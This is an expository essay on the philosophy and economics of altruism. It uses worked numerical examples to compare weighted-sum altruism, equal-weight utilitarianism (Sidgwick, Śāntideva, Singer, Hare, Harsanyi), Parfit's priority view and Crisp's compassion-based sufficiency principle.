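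Suppose Anna is planning a day out with her nephew. Her core ranking is museum, cinema, beach, and his is cinema, beach, museum. She gives each option 3, 2 or 1 points for its place in her ranking, adds α times its points in his, and picks the highest total. The museum scores 3 + α and the cinema 2 + 3α, so they go to the museum if α is below 0.5 and to the cinema if it is above. An aunt with a higher α is more altruistic in Dziewulski and Woźny's sense. They would not go to the beach at any positive α, because both prefer the cinema to it.

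Dziewulski and Woźny call a parent a paternalist if she always follows her own core preferences, whatever the descendant wants. Two paternalists with different preferences cannot be ranked by altruism, since an aunt who always chooses the museum suits some children and one who always chooses the beach suits others. An altruist is then anyone at least as altruistic as a paternalist with the same core preferences.

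Dziewulski and Woźny prove that a person fits this definition exactly when she obeys a form of the Pareto principle. If Anna's core preferences and her nephew's preferences both rank the cinema above the beach, she must prefer the cinema. She may go against him, or against her own core preferences, only when the two conflict. The proof also yields a test that does not require knowing her core preferences. If she would choose the museum over the beach against one child's wishes, she must make that choice for a child who prefers the museum.

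This condition is very easy to meet. A completely selfish aunt never goes against a preference that she and her nephew share, so she meets it. Dziewulski and Woźny accept her as a limiting case, but she also meets their definition of an antagonist, somebody who departs from her core preferences only to make the other person worse off. The man from the first section who was too ill to use his theatre ticket would count as an altruist even if he had let it go to waste. He had nothing to gain either way, and their condition, unlike the usual Pareto principle, does not require him to break the tie in somebody else's favour.

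Dziewulski and Woźny's definition of a paternalist also covers both selfishness and some forms of devotion. A mother who never thinks about her child and a mother who always overrules him for his own good are both paternalists, because both ignore his preferences when they choose. That is reasonable for a theory about responding to another person's wishes, but it omits the difference in motive that most people would mention first.

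The comparative part of the theory, which applies to people who give money, is more informative. Among altruists with the same core preferences, the more altruistic give more to the same recipient. Among antagonists, the more spiteful may give more, because a large gift can make the recipient feel guilty. The size of a gift is therefore poor evidence of altruism unless we also know whether the recipient wants it.

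### When the numbers change but the preferences do not

Rescaling Ben's utilities changed what Anna should do with the dose, and Dziewulski and Woźny avoid utility numbers because of this problem. In their example, a parent chooses between option 0, which is worth 0 to her, and option 1, which is worth 1. Her descendant prefers option 0. Utilities of 0 for option 0 and −1/2 for option 1 represent his preference, but so do utilities of 0 and −2. If the parent adds his utility to hers, option 0 totals 0 on both scales, while option 1 totals 1/2 on the first and −1 on the second. She should therefore choose option 1 on the first scale and option 0 on the second, even though neither person's preferences have changed.

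Adding up points from rankings does not remove the difficulty. Suppose Anna's α is 0.4, so the museum beats the cinema by 3.4 to 3.2. Then a zoo opens. Anna ranks it last, and her nephew ranks it just above the museum. With four options, the top place is worth 4 points, and the cinema now beats the museum by 4.6 to 4.4. The zoo has changed the result, although neither of them would choose it, because the points are themselves a scale that depends on the number of options. Dziewulski and Woźny's general definition avoids this because it compares choices without using points.

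Defenders of the weighted sum can reply that Anna does not need a scientific scale to care about Ben. Levy and Peart note that the economist Philip Wicksteed doubted that anyone could compare two people's feelings scientifically, but described ordinary people making such comparisons all the time. If Anna judges that the dose would do Ben one and a half times as much good as it would do her, she can use that judgement as the scale for her own decision. An observer who sees only her choices has no such judgement to rely on, so any value of λ he measures depends on the scale he chose.

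### Any weight at all

The weighted sum can describe almost any degree of concern, from hatred to self-sacrifice, and λ can differ for each person Anna knows and vary with circumstances. Clavien and Chapuisat describe a formula that multiplies the agent's welfare by the other person's welfare raised to a power *a*, so that the agent cares less about others when she is in need herself. Suppose *a* is 0.5, Anna's welfare is 8 and Ben's is 2. For small changes, Anna would give up about 2 units of welfare for each unit Ben gained. If their positions were reversed, she would give up only an eighth of a unit.

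A weighted sum can represent any degree of concern for others, so it cannot show which degree is right. Edgeworth, influenced by the philosopher Herbert Spencer, expected sympathy to grow as humanity evolved, until people counted each other's pleasures equally with their own. Even if he was right, his forecast would not give a selfish person today a reason to change. Hamilton's rule does not settle the right weight either. It multiplies the benefit to a man's full sister by one half because of the genes they share, but it does not follow that he should care about her half as much as he cares about himself.

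Spencer also argued that people who serve the enjoyment of others keep a keener taste for their own pleasures. The economist Vilfredo Pareto, in a passage that Levy and Peart quote, answered with the example of a man eating a chicken. Someone tells the man he would enjoy it more if he gave half to his neighbour, and he replies that he has tried this and prefers the whole chicken. Pareto says we may call him wicked, but we cannot prove to him by logic that he feels otherwise. Spencer may have meant only that sharing usually makes people happier, which could be true. That would give the man an instrumental reason to share, unless he turned out to be an exception.

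Suppose two sisters each face Anna's original choice about the dose. One has a λ of 0.9 and gives it to Ben, while the other has a λ of 0.1 and keeps it. Both have consistent preferences and have maximised their total utility. Anyone who thinks the second sister has done something wrong needs a principle for how much Ben should count.

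## Equal weight for everyone

The simplest principle of this kind sets λ at 1 for everyone. By that standard, the sister with a λ of 0.1 acts wrongly when she keeps the dose. The principle also limits self-sacrifice. If the dose were worth only 3 to Ben, a woman with a λ of 2 would still give it to him. That would also be a mistake, because she would give up 4 to produce 3.

### Sidgwick's axiom

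In *The Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick wanted moral principles as self-evident as the axiom that equals added to equals are equal. He thought the duty to keep promises, even if true, was not self-evident because it needed a further reason to support it.

Sidgwick started from prudence. A person's good on the whole includes the good of every part of her life, and she has no reason to care less about one moment merely because it comes later than another. He then applied the same reasoning to individuals. The good of all individuals together forms a larger whole, and from "the point of view" of the universe, no one person's good matters more than another's. He added that a rational being ought to aim at good in general, not only at one part of it. From these two claims he derived a maxim of benevolence, that each of us should regard anyone else's good as much as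 our own.

The maxim has exceptions when the other person's good is smaller, less certain, or harder for the agent to bring about. If Anna could post the dose to a stranger who would gain 6 from it, but the parcel had only an even chance of arriving, the expected gain would be 3. She should then keep the dose, even though her λ for the stranger is still 1.

An egoist can accept the first claim, that no one's good matters more than anyone else's from the point of view of the universe, and reject the second by denying that he must take that point of view. The comparison with prudence does not fully answer him, because Anna will be there tomorrow to spend the money she saves today, but she will never feel Ben's relief. Sidgwick could not show that the egoist was irrational, and he ended the book without reconciling the two views.

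### Suffering without an owner

The Buddhist monk Śāntideva, who lived in India around 700 CE, had already attacked the egoist on this point. His poem *Bodhicaryāvatāra* describes the life of a bodhisattva, someone who has vowed to free all beings from suffering. As translated in Bodhicitta's online edition (*Bodhicaryāvatāra · Verse 8.94*), Śāntideva resolves to end other people's suffering because it is suffering just like his own. He then asks what is so special about him that he should protect only himself, when everyone dislikes pain equally.

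Someone might favor himself because he has a special relation to his own future self. Śāntideva replies that people guard against their future pain even though, like other people's pain, it does not hurt them now. He adds that if each sufferer should look after his own pain, the hand has no reason to protect the foot. In a commentary that Bodhicitta reproduces, an objector says these cases differ because a hand and a foot belong to one body, and youth and old age to one life, while two people are unconnected. Śāntideva responds that a life is like a queue and a body like an army. There is no queue beyond the people standing in it, and no self beyond a series of experiences. He concludes that no suffering belongs to anyone, so the only reason to prevent any of it is that it is suffering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Śāntideva* calls this the Ownerless Suffering Argument.

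In the next verse, according to Bodhicitta, Śāntideva answers the objection that no suffering needs preventing. He says that all beings agree in wanting to avoid suffering, and that if it does not matter in others, it does not matter in oneself. The egoist is therefore inconsistent unless he has a reason to treat his own pain differently, but he may have one even without a self. The people in a queue do stand in a certain order, and Anna's memories and plans connect her far more closely to the woman she will be tomorrow than to Ben. If those connections justify concern, they justify more concern for herself, some for her friends and little for strangers. The agreement about suffering also supports Śāntideva less than it seems to, since what most people agree on is wanting to avoid their own.

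Scholars disagree about how far the argument is Śāntideva's own. Garfield, Jenkins and Priest (2014) report that the verses on ownerless suffering appear to be later additions to the poem, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Śāntideva probably added them himself. Stephen Harris regards the argument as a teaching device, because it relies on a theory of what exists that Śāntideva's own school rejected. The simpler argument that one person's pain is like another's does not depend on that theory, and Śāntideva also opened the verses of his other major work with it.

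### Like interests and matching preferences

The philosopher Peter Singer reached a similar conclusion without a theory of the self. In *Practical Ethics* (1979), he proposed that we give the same weight to the like interests of everyone our actions affect, so a pain of a given strength and duration counts the same whoever feels it.

Equal consideration can require unequal treatment. Singer imagines a rescuer with two shots of morphine who finds one earthquake victim in agony with a crushed leg and another in slight pain. The rescuer should give both shots to the first victim, because even the second shot would relieve more pain than it would if given to the other victim. In another case, the rescuer has supplies for only one patient and can save either a healthy person's leg or a toe of someone who has already lost a leg. Equal consideration favours saving the leg, although this leaves the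 worse-off victim further behind.

The principle also covers beings with nothing to offer in return. Sidgwick wrote that utilitarians count the happiness of all beings capable of pleasure and pain. A farmer who follows the principle therefore has to count his calf's pain. Sidgwick noted that some moralists recommended kindness to animals only as practice for kindness to people, and he thought this view was hard-hearted by the standards of common sense.

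R. M. Hare tried to derive equal weight from what moral words mean. His argument in *Moral Thinking* (1981) starts from the claim that a moral judgement must apply to every case of the same kind, no matter who is in which position. If Anna judges that she ought to keep the dose, she must accept that Ben should keep it if their positions were reversed, so that he had 4 to gain and she had his pain and his wishes. Hare then claims that she cannot fully imagine what Ben wants without coming to want, just as strongly, to get the dose if she were in his place. She now has two preferences of her own, one of strength 4 to keep the dose in the actual case and one of strength 6 to get it in the reversed case. A single judgement must cover both cases, so she follows the stronger preference and gives the dose away.

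This turns a conflict between two people into a conflict within one, and it depends mostly on the second claim. That claim is plausible for pain, since hardly anyone can vividly imagine being in agony and not want it to stop. It is less plausible for wishes in general, because Anna can understand exactly how much an addict craves a drug and still hope that, if she were ever addicted, somebody would hide it from her. Hare also conceded that a person can avoid his conclusion by making no moral judgements at all.

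### An equal chance of being anyone

The economist John Harsanyi put the same exchange of places in terms of probability. Harsanyi (1953), in *Cardinal utility in welfare economics and in the theory of risk-taking*, modelled moral judgements as the preferences of someone who does not know which position in society will be hers. In its mature form, the argument has three parts:

- The observer has the same chance, 1/*n*, of being each of the *n* people.
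- If she turns out to be Ben, she has his tastes as well as his circumstances, so she values his outcomes as he does.
- She chooses between uncertain prospects by expected utility.

It follows that she ranks each option by

(1/*n*) × (U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ)

where U₁ is her utility for living as the first person if that option is chosen, and so on. With Anna and Ben, keeping the dose is worth ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2 to her and giving it away is worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 6 = 3, so she favours giving.

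For a fixed group, the option with the highest total welfare also has the highest average, but it may not when the number of people changes. If a third person with a welfare of 3 joins two people who have 5 each, the total rises from 10 to 13 while the average falls from 5 to about 4.3.

William Vickrey made a similar argument in 1945, but his observer kept her own tastes. Mongin (2001) objects in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics* that this is not impartial enough to support a moral judgement. An observer who imagined herself in Ben's bed with her own tastes would want the painkiller, even on the night when Ben would rather stay awake for his daughter. Harsanyi's second condition avoids that mistake.

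The observer has to put both lives on a single scale to compare being Anna with the dose to being Ben with it, and two impartial observers may do this differently. If one of them puts Ben's gain at 3 instead of 6, giving the dose is worth 1.5 to her and keeping it is worth 2, so she tells Anna to keep it. Mongin argues that Harsanyi needs all observers to have the same preferences over such lives but never justifies this assumption.

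Mongin also questions the assumption of equal chances. Someone who knows nothing about who she will be need not conclude that every position is equally likely. If she puts the chance of being Anna at 0.7, keeping the dose beats giving it by 2.8 to 1.8. Harsanyi could reply that equal chances express the idea that nobody is special, not a guess about the facts. That is reasonable, but it makes equal treatment a premise, while the argument was supposed to derive it from impartiality alone.

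### A proof with two people

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, gave a second argument that doesn't require anyone to imagine being someone else. He assumed that Anna's good, Ben's good and an observer's moral ranking each satisfy the axioms of expected utility. He linked them by the Pareto principle, applied to gambles as well as to certain outcomes. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. Harsanyi proved that the observer must then rank prospects by a weighted sum of individual utilities.

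Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, illustrate the proof with two people dividing fruit. The same steps work with numbers. Let each person's best outcome have a utility of 1 and their worst 0. On the observer's moral scale, the best outcome for both has a value of 1 and the worst for both 0. Suppose she gives 0.4 to the outcome that is best for Anna and worst for Ben, and 0.6 to the reverse. What value must she give to an outcome in which Anna's utility is 0.8 and Ben's is 0.5?

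Consider two gambles on a fair coin.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Together | Anna 0.8, Ben 0.5 | Anna 0, Ben 0 |
| Separately | Anna 0.8, Ben 0 | Anna 0, Ben 0.5 |

In both gambles, Anna has a 50% chance of getting 0.8 and otherwise gets 0, and Ben has a 50% chance of getting 0.5 and otherwise gets 0. Since neither has any reason to prefer one gamble to the other, the Pareto principle implies that the gambles are equally good overall.

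The observer can work out the value of the second gamble. For Anna, an outcome of 0.8 is as good as an 80% chance of her best outcome and a 20% chance of her worst. If Ben is at 0 either way, the observer must also judge the two equally good, so Anna at 0.8 with Ben at 0 is worth 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. By the same reasoning, Ben at 0.5 with Anna at 0 is worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. The second gamble gives an even chance of each, so it is worth 0.31.

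The first gamble must also be worth 0.31. It gives an even chance of the outcome in question or an outcome worth 0, so the outcome in question is worth 0.62, which is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5. We get this weighted sum without assuming that the observer adds people's utilities. Expected utility adds values across outcomes, weighted by their chances, and the Pareto principle extends that addition to people.

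An observer who dislikes inequality might object to the comparison of the gambles, because the second is certain to leave one person with nothing while the other gains. Under Harsanyi's premises, she may count this inequality only if it affects Anna or Ben. Other critics, such as the economist Peter Diamond, reject the independence axiom for the observer on grounds of fairness.

The proof would have worked just as well with weights of 0.99 and 0.01 as with the example's 0.4 and 0.6, because the Pareto principle requires only that both be above zero. Ben's larger weight doesn't mean that the observer favours him, since his best outcome may do him more good than Anna's does her. Deriving equal weights requires being able to compare levels of welfare between people, and adding what Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call the Principle of Impartiality, which holds that two outcomes are equally good if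 they differ only in who has which level of welfare. On this principle, Anna at 6 and Ben at 0 on a common scale is as good as the reverse. Weights of 0.4 and 0.6 give 2.4 for the first outcome and 3.6 for the second, and only equal weights give both the same value.

The theorem explains why an impartial observer should add people's utilities, but the equal weights come from a separate moral premise. These utilities are derived from gambles, and Amartya Sen objected that they need not measure how much welfare a person has.

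Harsanyi also relied on a third argument, due to Marcus Fleming, that doesn't involve gambles. It assumes that if a choice affects only Anna and Ben, the right answer doesn't depend on how well off Cara is. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that one can then use a small gain to one person as a unit, measure everyone's holdings in steps of that moral value, and compare outcomes by counting steps. People who care about equality may reject the assumption, since a gain that would put Ben level with Cara might put Anna far ahead of her.

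None of these theorems gives Anna a reason to choose as the observer would. The sister with a λ of 0.1 could accept every step, agree that giving the dose away is better overall, and still keep it. Showing that she acts wrongly also requires Sidgwick's second claim, that a rational being ought to aim at the good in general, or another premise that supports the same conclusion.

### Special ties

Most people think that Anna owes more to her daughter than to a stranger. Sidgwick acknowledged that the ordinary duty of benevolence seems to fall short of his maxim. He explained that even someone who aims at everyone's good should in practice attend mainly to a limited number of people, usually those closest to them. Anna knows what her daughter likes to eat and will notice if she has a fever, but she can do little for a child she doesn't know.

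This justifies a good deal of partiality without giving anyone extra weight, but the justification depends on the facts. Anna might be able to buy her daughter a birthday present that does 6 units of good, or safely send the same money abroad, where it would do a sick child 60 units of good. Knowing her daughter better would then no longer be enough to justify buying the present. People who believe in special ties generally think she would still owe her daughter something.

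The disagreement is about aims. Philosophers, following Derek Parfit, call a theory agent-relative if it gives different people different aims, such as each parent's aim that his or her own children flourish. An equal-weight theory is agent-neutral because it gives everyone the same aim, that all children flourish. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit used cases with the structure of the harvest game to show that agent-relative aims can defeat themselves. For example, two mothers might each have an afternoon to teach one child. Each could do her own child 3 units of good, or the other's child 5, because she knows the subject that child is failing. Each child gains 3 if both mothers put their own child first, but 5 if both are neutral. However, the mothers could get the same result by agreeing to swap, so the case does not show that they were wrong to care more about their own children.

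Bernard Williams objected to how impartial theories bring personal ties under a general rule. He described a man who could save only one of two people in danger, one of whom was his wife. A moral theorist might permit him to save her because it is generally acceptable to save one's wife in such situations. Williams wrote that a husband who needed that permission would have "one thought too many". His wife might reasonably hope that the thought that she was his wife would be enough to move him to save her.

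### One among billions

Under an equal-weight rule, Anna's interests count only as those of one person among some eight billion. Suppose everyone's welfare is the square root of what they have, and Anna has 100 units while a very large number of strangers have 4 each. Giving one unit to a stranger lowers her welfare by about 0.05 and raises the stranger's by about 0.24, so the rule requires her to keep giving. Giving one unit each to 96 strangers would leave her with 4 and reduce her welfare from 10 to 2, but raise theirs by about 23 in total.

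Singer accepted a similar conclusion in his essay *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972). The stronger of the two principles he considered requires people to give until giving more would harm them as much as it would help the recipient. Śāntideva was at least as strict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that a bodhisattva who neglects the relief of suffering "even for a moment" has failed in his vow. But he advised against giving one's life for someone less compassionate, reasoning that this would leave the world worse off. Similarly, Anna may keep enough to stay healthy and go on earning, because she can then give more next year.

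Even with a λ of 0.5 for each stranger, Anna should give away 84 of her 100. She could keep everything only if λ were 0.2 or less. Much of the demand therefore comes from the number of people in need and how little they have, so it also applies to anyone who gives strangers a substantial weight.

Sidgwick thought that ordinary people already accept the principle behind these demands. He believed a plain man would say it was wrong to seek his own happiness if this would certainly deprive someone else of greater happiness and benefit no one else. The man probably would say so, but the question concerns a single sacrifice, and he might answer differently if he knew that he would face it every day until he had almost nothing left. Defenders of the rule can fairly ask at which sacrifice he may stop, and why. They can also point out that Anna's burden is so heavy because other people do not give.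 If there were as many people with 100 as with 4, and all the rich ones gave, each would stop at 52. Her critics may think it unfair that she has to make up for everyone else, but this unfairness does not make a stranger who has 4 need her help any less.

### A standard of rightness

Utilitarians commonly reply to both Williams and the charge of excessive demands that equal weight is a standard for judging which acts are right, and that people need not think about it when they decide what to do. As Sidgwick put it, the end that makes acts right need not always be the end we consciously aim at. If people produce more happiness by acting from affection than from universal benevolence, then by the utilitarian standard they should act from affection.

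Hare built this reply into a two-level theory. In everyday life, people should follow simple rules and feelings, such as loyalty to friends, that usually lead to good results. They should weigh everyone's preferences only when choosing which rules to live by or when the rules conflict. A husband on a riverbank is in no position to calculate, and a man disposed to calculate there would probably be a colder husband in the rest of his marriage.

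The standard can favour devotion, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a devoted marriage produces 100 units more good than a dutiful one, but in one marriage in a thousand, devotion leads someone to save a spouse instead of two strangers, for a net loss of 1,000 units. The average loss from devotion is then 1 unit per marriage, against a gain of 100. Similar reasoning limits what the standard requires of Anna, since a person who tries to live on 4 may give up within a month, while one who gives away a tenth of her income may keep it up for life. Anna would still do more good by giving more, if she could keep that up too.

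On the riverbank, though, saving the two strangers would do more good. Gauthier faced the same gap between disposition and act. A utilitarian can say that the husband acts wrongly, but from a motive that nobody should want him to lose. This reply is consistent and answers the complaint that the theory would make people bad husbands, but it is still odd to tell a man who has just saved his wife from drowning that he acted wrongly.

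In *The point of view of the universe*, Williams (2009) argued that Sidgwick's impartial standpoint separates the theory that justifies a person's dispositions from the dispositions, which make up much of his moral identity. A husband sees his wife as irreplaceable, but from the universe's point of view, his seeing her that way is a useful arrangement. Williams thought that this division leads to an esoteric morality, which some people understand and others merely live by. If believing in equal weight made ordinary people worse spouses and friends, then by that standard it would be better to keep the idea from them. A defender can reply that many parents know that family affection is good for society and still love their children, holding both points of view without much strain.

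Compassion often does well by this standard, because it moves people to help quickly and without expecting anything in return. Anna hears Ben groan and brings him the dose before she has compared 6 with 4. But by that measure, her compassion is valuable for its results, as habit or fear of disgrace would be if they relieved more pain. The standard also sometimes gives her reason to resist compassion, such as when the same dose would do 9 units of good for a stranger she cannot hear. Ben has no complaint about how she counts his interests, but he might still be hurt to learn that she approves of caring about him only as long as nothing else would do more good.

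## Extra weight for those who suffer

Suppose the dose would do Anna 4 units of good and Ben only 3. Anna has a sore wrist, while Ben is in agony from an illness that the drug barely relieves. Under an equal-weight rule, Anna should keep the dose. Many people would still expect a compassionate person to give it to Ben, because they think a gain matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off.

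### The priority view

In *Equality or Priority?*, Parfit called this idea the Priority View: "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." An equal-weight rule already favours feeding the hungry first, because food does them more good. Parfit assumes a unit of welfare is roughly the same benefit to anyone, but on the Priority View it matters more when it goes to someone with less welfare.

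A simple version adds up the square roots of each person's welfare. Raising someone from 1 to 4 adds 1 to the total, because the square root goes from 1 to 2. Raising someone from 100 to 121 also adds 1, because the square root goes from 10 to 11. So 3 units for the person at 1 matter as much as 21 for the person at 100. If Ben is at 1 and Anna at 96, the dose adds 1 to the total if he takes it and about 0.2 if she does, so she should give it to him. In effect, her λ for him depends on how badly off they both are, not on how close their relationship is.

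The view does not specify how much priority the worse off should have. The philosopher Thomas Nagel imagined a parent with one healthy child and one who has a painful handicap. In Parfit's figures, moving to a city with special treatment would put the healthy child at 20 and the other at 10, while a suburb would put them at 25 and 9. Nagel thought it more urgent to benefit the handicapped child, although other considerations might outweigh that urgency. If we add the square roots of the children's welfare, the suburb scores higher, at 8 to the city's 7.63. If we use a steeper formula, which counts a person's welfare *w* as −1/*w*, the city scores slightly higher, at −0.150 to the suburb's −0.151. Parfit offers no formula and says we must use our judgement.

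People often confuse priority with equality. Suppose everyone could be at 9, or half could be at 99 and half at 100. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself must say that the first outcome is better in one respect, although it is far worse for everybody. She must also say that it would be in one way better to blind the sighted, even if this did nothing for the blind. Parfit calls this the Levelling Down Objection. A supporter of the priority view sees nothing good in making better-off people worse off when nobody benefits, because she cares about how badly off each person is and not about how people compare.

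The philosopher Richard Norman argued in 1999 that priority and equality both have a place. He held that priority expresses benevolent and sympathetic concern, whereas equality is a conception of social justice that priority cannot replace. Suppose a hospital pays two nurses different salaries for the same work, and both live comfortably. The lower-paid nurse can complain of injustice, though nobody need feel sorry for her. If Norman is right, even a fully compassionate person could overlook her complaint.

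### Crisp's compassionate spectator

Crisp (2003), in *Equality, Priority, and Compassion*, objects that the priority view still lets small gains for comfortable people, if there are enough of them, outweigh great relief for miserable ones. In his example, raising a person's welfare from 1 to 2 has a moral value of 100, raising it from 2 to 3 has a value of 99, and so on down to 3 for a rise from 98 to 99. Ten people in pain are at 1, and 15,000 others are at 98. Relieving the pain would lift each of the ten to 51, which is worth 3,775 per person and 37,750 in all. Giving each of the 15,000 a really good chocolate would lift them to 99, which is worth 3 × 15,000 = 45,000. With these values, the priority view implies that we should give out the chocolates and leave the ten in pain.

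Always helping the worst-off person first would avoid this, but it would also put giving that person a chocolate ahead of relieving the serious pain of a thousand people who were only slightly better off. Another possible fix is to give less weight to each additional well-off beneficiary. Crisp tests this fix with a case he calls Beverly Hills, in which the numbers stand for welfare, not money.

| | 10 Rich | 10,000 Super-rich |
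|---|---|---|
| As things are | 80 | 90 |
| Lafite 1982 for the Rich | 82 | 90 |
| Latour 1982 for the Super-rich | 80 | 92 |

If we discount the number of well-off people heavily enough, the ten Rich should get the wine. Crisp finds this absurd. He adds that even if the groups were the same size, there would be no reason to favour the Rich. He concludes that above a certain level, being worse off than someone else gives a person no priority. A defender of the priority view can reply that the Rich do have priority, but too little to notice. If we value well-being by its square root, a gain of 2 counts only about 6% more for a Rich person than for a Super-rich one.

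Crisp uses compassion to explain why priority should stop. Adam Smith thought we judge our own conduct by imagining how an impartial spectator would see it. Utilitarians often imagine a benevolent spectator, who counts equal gains equally. Crisp's spectator is compassionate. She puts herself in everyone's place and cares more about people the worse off they are, but her compassion ends once a person's life is good enough. From this he derives the Compassion Principle:

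- Benefits to people below the threshold have absolute priority over benefits to people above it, unless they are trivial.
- Below the threshold, a benefit matters more the worse off the recipients are, the more of them there are, and the larger it is.
- Above the threshold, nobody has priority.

Now the ten people in pain come before the 15,000, and the Rich have no special claim to the wine. Crisp does not set an exact threshold, but he suggests that eighty years of high-quality life would be enough for any being.

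### Temkin's objection from fairness

Temkin (2003), in *Egalitarianism Defended*, suspects that the names used in the Beverly Hills example mislead readers. He thinks they picture film stars with more money than they can use, assume the stars are all equally well off, and so see no reason to favour any of them.

Temkin imagines that his two daughters, Andrea and Becky, both have excellent lives, but Andrea's is slightly better in every way that matters. Andrea also finds a $20 bill on her walk every week, and Becky never does. If Temkin saw a bill on the path, he would cover it with his foot until Andrea had passed, so that Becky could find it. He would do this because he thinks it unfair that Becky is worse off than her sister through no fault of her own, not out of compassion, since her life lacks nothing important. He thinks this unfairness gives him a reason to favour her however well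 off they both are.

Temkin also argues that fairness differs from compassion when people are miserable. John might be miserable because he knowingly made a bad choice, or because a tree limb fell on him during a walk. Temkin would feel compassion for him in both cases, but a stronger pull to help after the accident, because only then is John's situation unfair.

Crisp (2003), in *Egalitarianism and Compassion*, answers that the spectator has a "theorized" version of the virtue, not the everyday emotion, which is strongest when we witness the suffering or are close to the sufferer. Her compassion responds only to people's just claims, so she might feel less for John, or none, if he brought his misery on himself.

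Crisp would also let Becky find the money, but because she would enjoy the novelty more than her sister would enjoy another windfall. He then changes the story so that Temkin can keep the bill from Andrea only by kicking it into a stream. On Temkin's view, there is some reason to kick it, since this would stop Andrea from getting further ahead, even though Becky would gain nothing. Temkin can accept that, because he thinks other values may outweigh fairness. People who see no reason at all to kick the bill will side with Crisp.

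Crisp's answer to the case of John weakens his argument for the threshold. If the spectator's compassion responds only to just claims, we have to know which claims are just before we can say what she would feel. Benbaji, in *Sufficiency or Priority?* (2006), objects that the argument is therefore circular. Crisp says the spectator's concern for a well-off person with a severe headache is "mere" benevolence. A supporter of the priority view could say the spectator feels compassion for anyone in pain, however good the rest of their life is. Crisp needs an independent account of justice to show this is wrong.

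### A jump at the threshold

Crisp acknowledges that his principle has an awkward result. Suppose the threshold is 25, one person is at 22 and everyone in a large group is at 26. We can raise either the one person to 24 or everyone in the group to 100. If a gain of 2 is not trivial, the principle favours the one person, however large the group. Crisp accepts this because he thinks there is something special to be said for benefiting the worst-off person.

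The principle also attaches enormous importance to small differences near the line. Suppose that Ben is at 24 and could gain 1, a nontrivial amount, while a thousand people at 26 could each gain 74. The principle puts Ben first. If he had started at 25 instead, his gain would count as 1 against their 74,000, and they would come first. Hardly anyone thinks we can measure welfare precisely enough to let a difference of one unit settle the matter.

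Benbaji describes but does not adopt a weaker view, on which priority decreases as people approach the threshold and reaches zero there. For example, a small gain to someone at welfare *w* could have a weight of 1 + (25 − *w*)/5 up to the threshold and 1 above it.

| Ben's welfare | Weight with absolute priority | Weight with fading priority |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | unlimited | 5 |
| 15 | unlimited | 3 |
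| 24 | unlimited | 1.2 |
| 25 | 1 | 1 |

Fading priority removes the jump and gives Crisp the result he wants in Beverly Hills. But it brings back the problem of the chocolates, because with these weights the chocolates are worth 15,000, while lifting the ten people in pain from 1 to 51 is worth about 1,076.

The weaker view makes it easier to decide where to put the threshold. The philosopher Richard Arneson doubts that any point on a smooth scale of welfare marks the level at which a person has "enough". If priority fades, a theorist can set the threshold very high, since little changes when a person crosses it. Benbaji points out that Crisp cannot do the same, because he would then have to give absolute priority to people who are already doing very well.

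Benbaji explains differently why the chocolates should lose. He thinks the size of each person's gain matters more than the number of people who gain, and escaping severe pain is a large benefit to each of the ten. He imagines 100,000 young patients who will die in two days. We can pay for a medicine that cures one of them or for one that gives all of them a very pleasant day. He would choose the cure, even if the pleasant days added up to more welfare. This explanation doesn't require absolute priority, but Benbaji accepts that a very large number of small gains could still outweigh a large one.

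### Being badly off and being in pain

Compassion responds to suffering, and someone can suffer without being badly off on the whole. Parfit imagines a choice between treating a painful illness that occasionally afflicts the rich and subsidising seaside holidays for an equal number of poor people. He stipulates that the treatment would bring little relief, so the holidays would bring a larger benefit to people with worse lives. Someone who would still fund the treatment cares more about relieving suffering than about helping the worse off. Parfit thinks this view is not absurd, but he sets it aside as a different subject.

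Crisp wants his principle to take account of both a person's present state and her life as a whole, though he doesn't say how to combine them. In one of his cases, a rich woman whose welfare over her whole life is at 100 is dying painfully and is now at 5, while a poor person is always at 30. He thinks compassion favours buying her pain relief over giving the poor person a small lasting benefit. In another case, the rich woman has only a bad headache, which brings her down to 10 for the day, and the poor person is always at 10. A spare cinema ticket would do them equal good, and Crisp thinks the poor person should get it.

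A being can also have a low level of welfare without suffering. Crisp describes a contented dog at a welfare level of 3 and a thousand people in considerable pain at 6. Relieving the pain would raise the people to 20, and better biscuits would raise the dog to 4. If the threshold is 5, the Compassion Principle gives the biscuits priority. Crisp is willing to entertain this, and says he can bring himself to feel what he believes to be compassion for contented animals. Most people would feel compassion for the thousand people instead, which fits better with a theory that gives extra weight to suffering itself.

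### Suffering against happiness

Jamie Mayerfeld defends a theory of this kind in *Suffering and Moral Responsibility* (1999). In *Suffering and happiness*, Vinding (2020) quotes his comparison between anaesthetic for surgical patients and an imaginary drug that produces joy as intense as the pain the anaesthetic prevents. Mayerfeld thinks providing the drug would be less important than providing the anaesthetic, even if the drug had no drawbacks.

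This judgement has two possible explanations. Woodard, in *The Value and Significance of Ill-Being*, distinguishes how much equal quantities of good and bad contribute to the value of a person's life from how much equal quantities of well-being and ill-being matter morally. Agony may be worse for the patient than an equally intense joy would be good for her, in which case an equal-weight rule would already favour the anaesthetic. Mayerfeld's example supports extra weight for suffering only if the anaesthetic would still matter more when both recipients benefited equally.

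Suppose Anna can either spare Ben 6 units of pain or give many other people a small pleasure worth 1 unit each. If relief counts ten times as much as pleasure, she should help Ben unless more than 60 people would get the pleasure. On a stricter view, she should help him even if a billion people would. Vinding argues for that kind of ranking. He thinks a person in agony has a problem that urgently needs solving, whereas somebody who is untroubled but could be happier does not. (Schopenhauer went further, and held that all pleasure is only deliverance from some want.)

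When people accept pain for the sake of pleasure in their own lives, as with a visit to the dentist, the person who bears the pain also gets the benefit. Karl Popper, whom Vinding quotes, objected especially to weighing "one man's pain by another man's pleasure".

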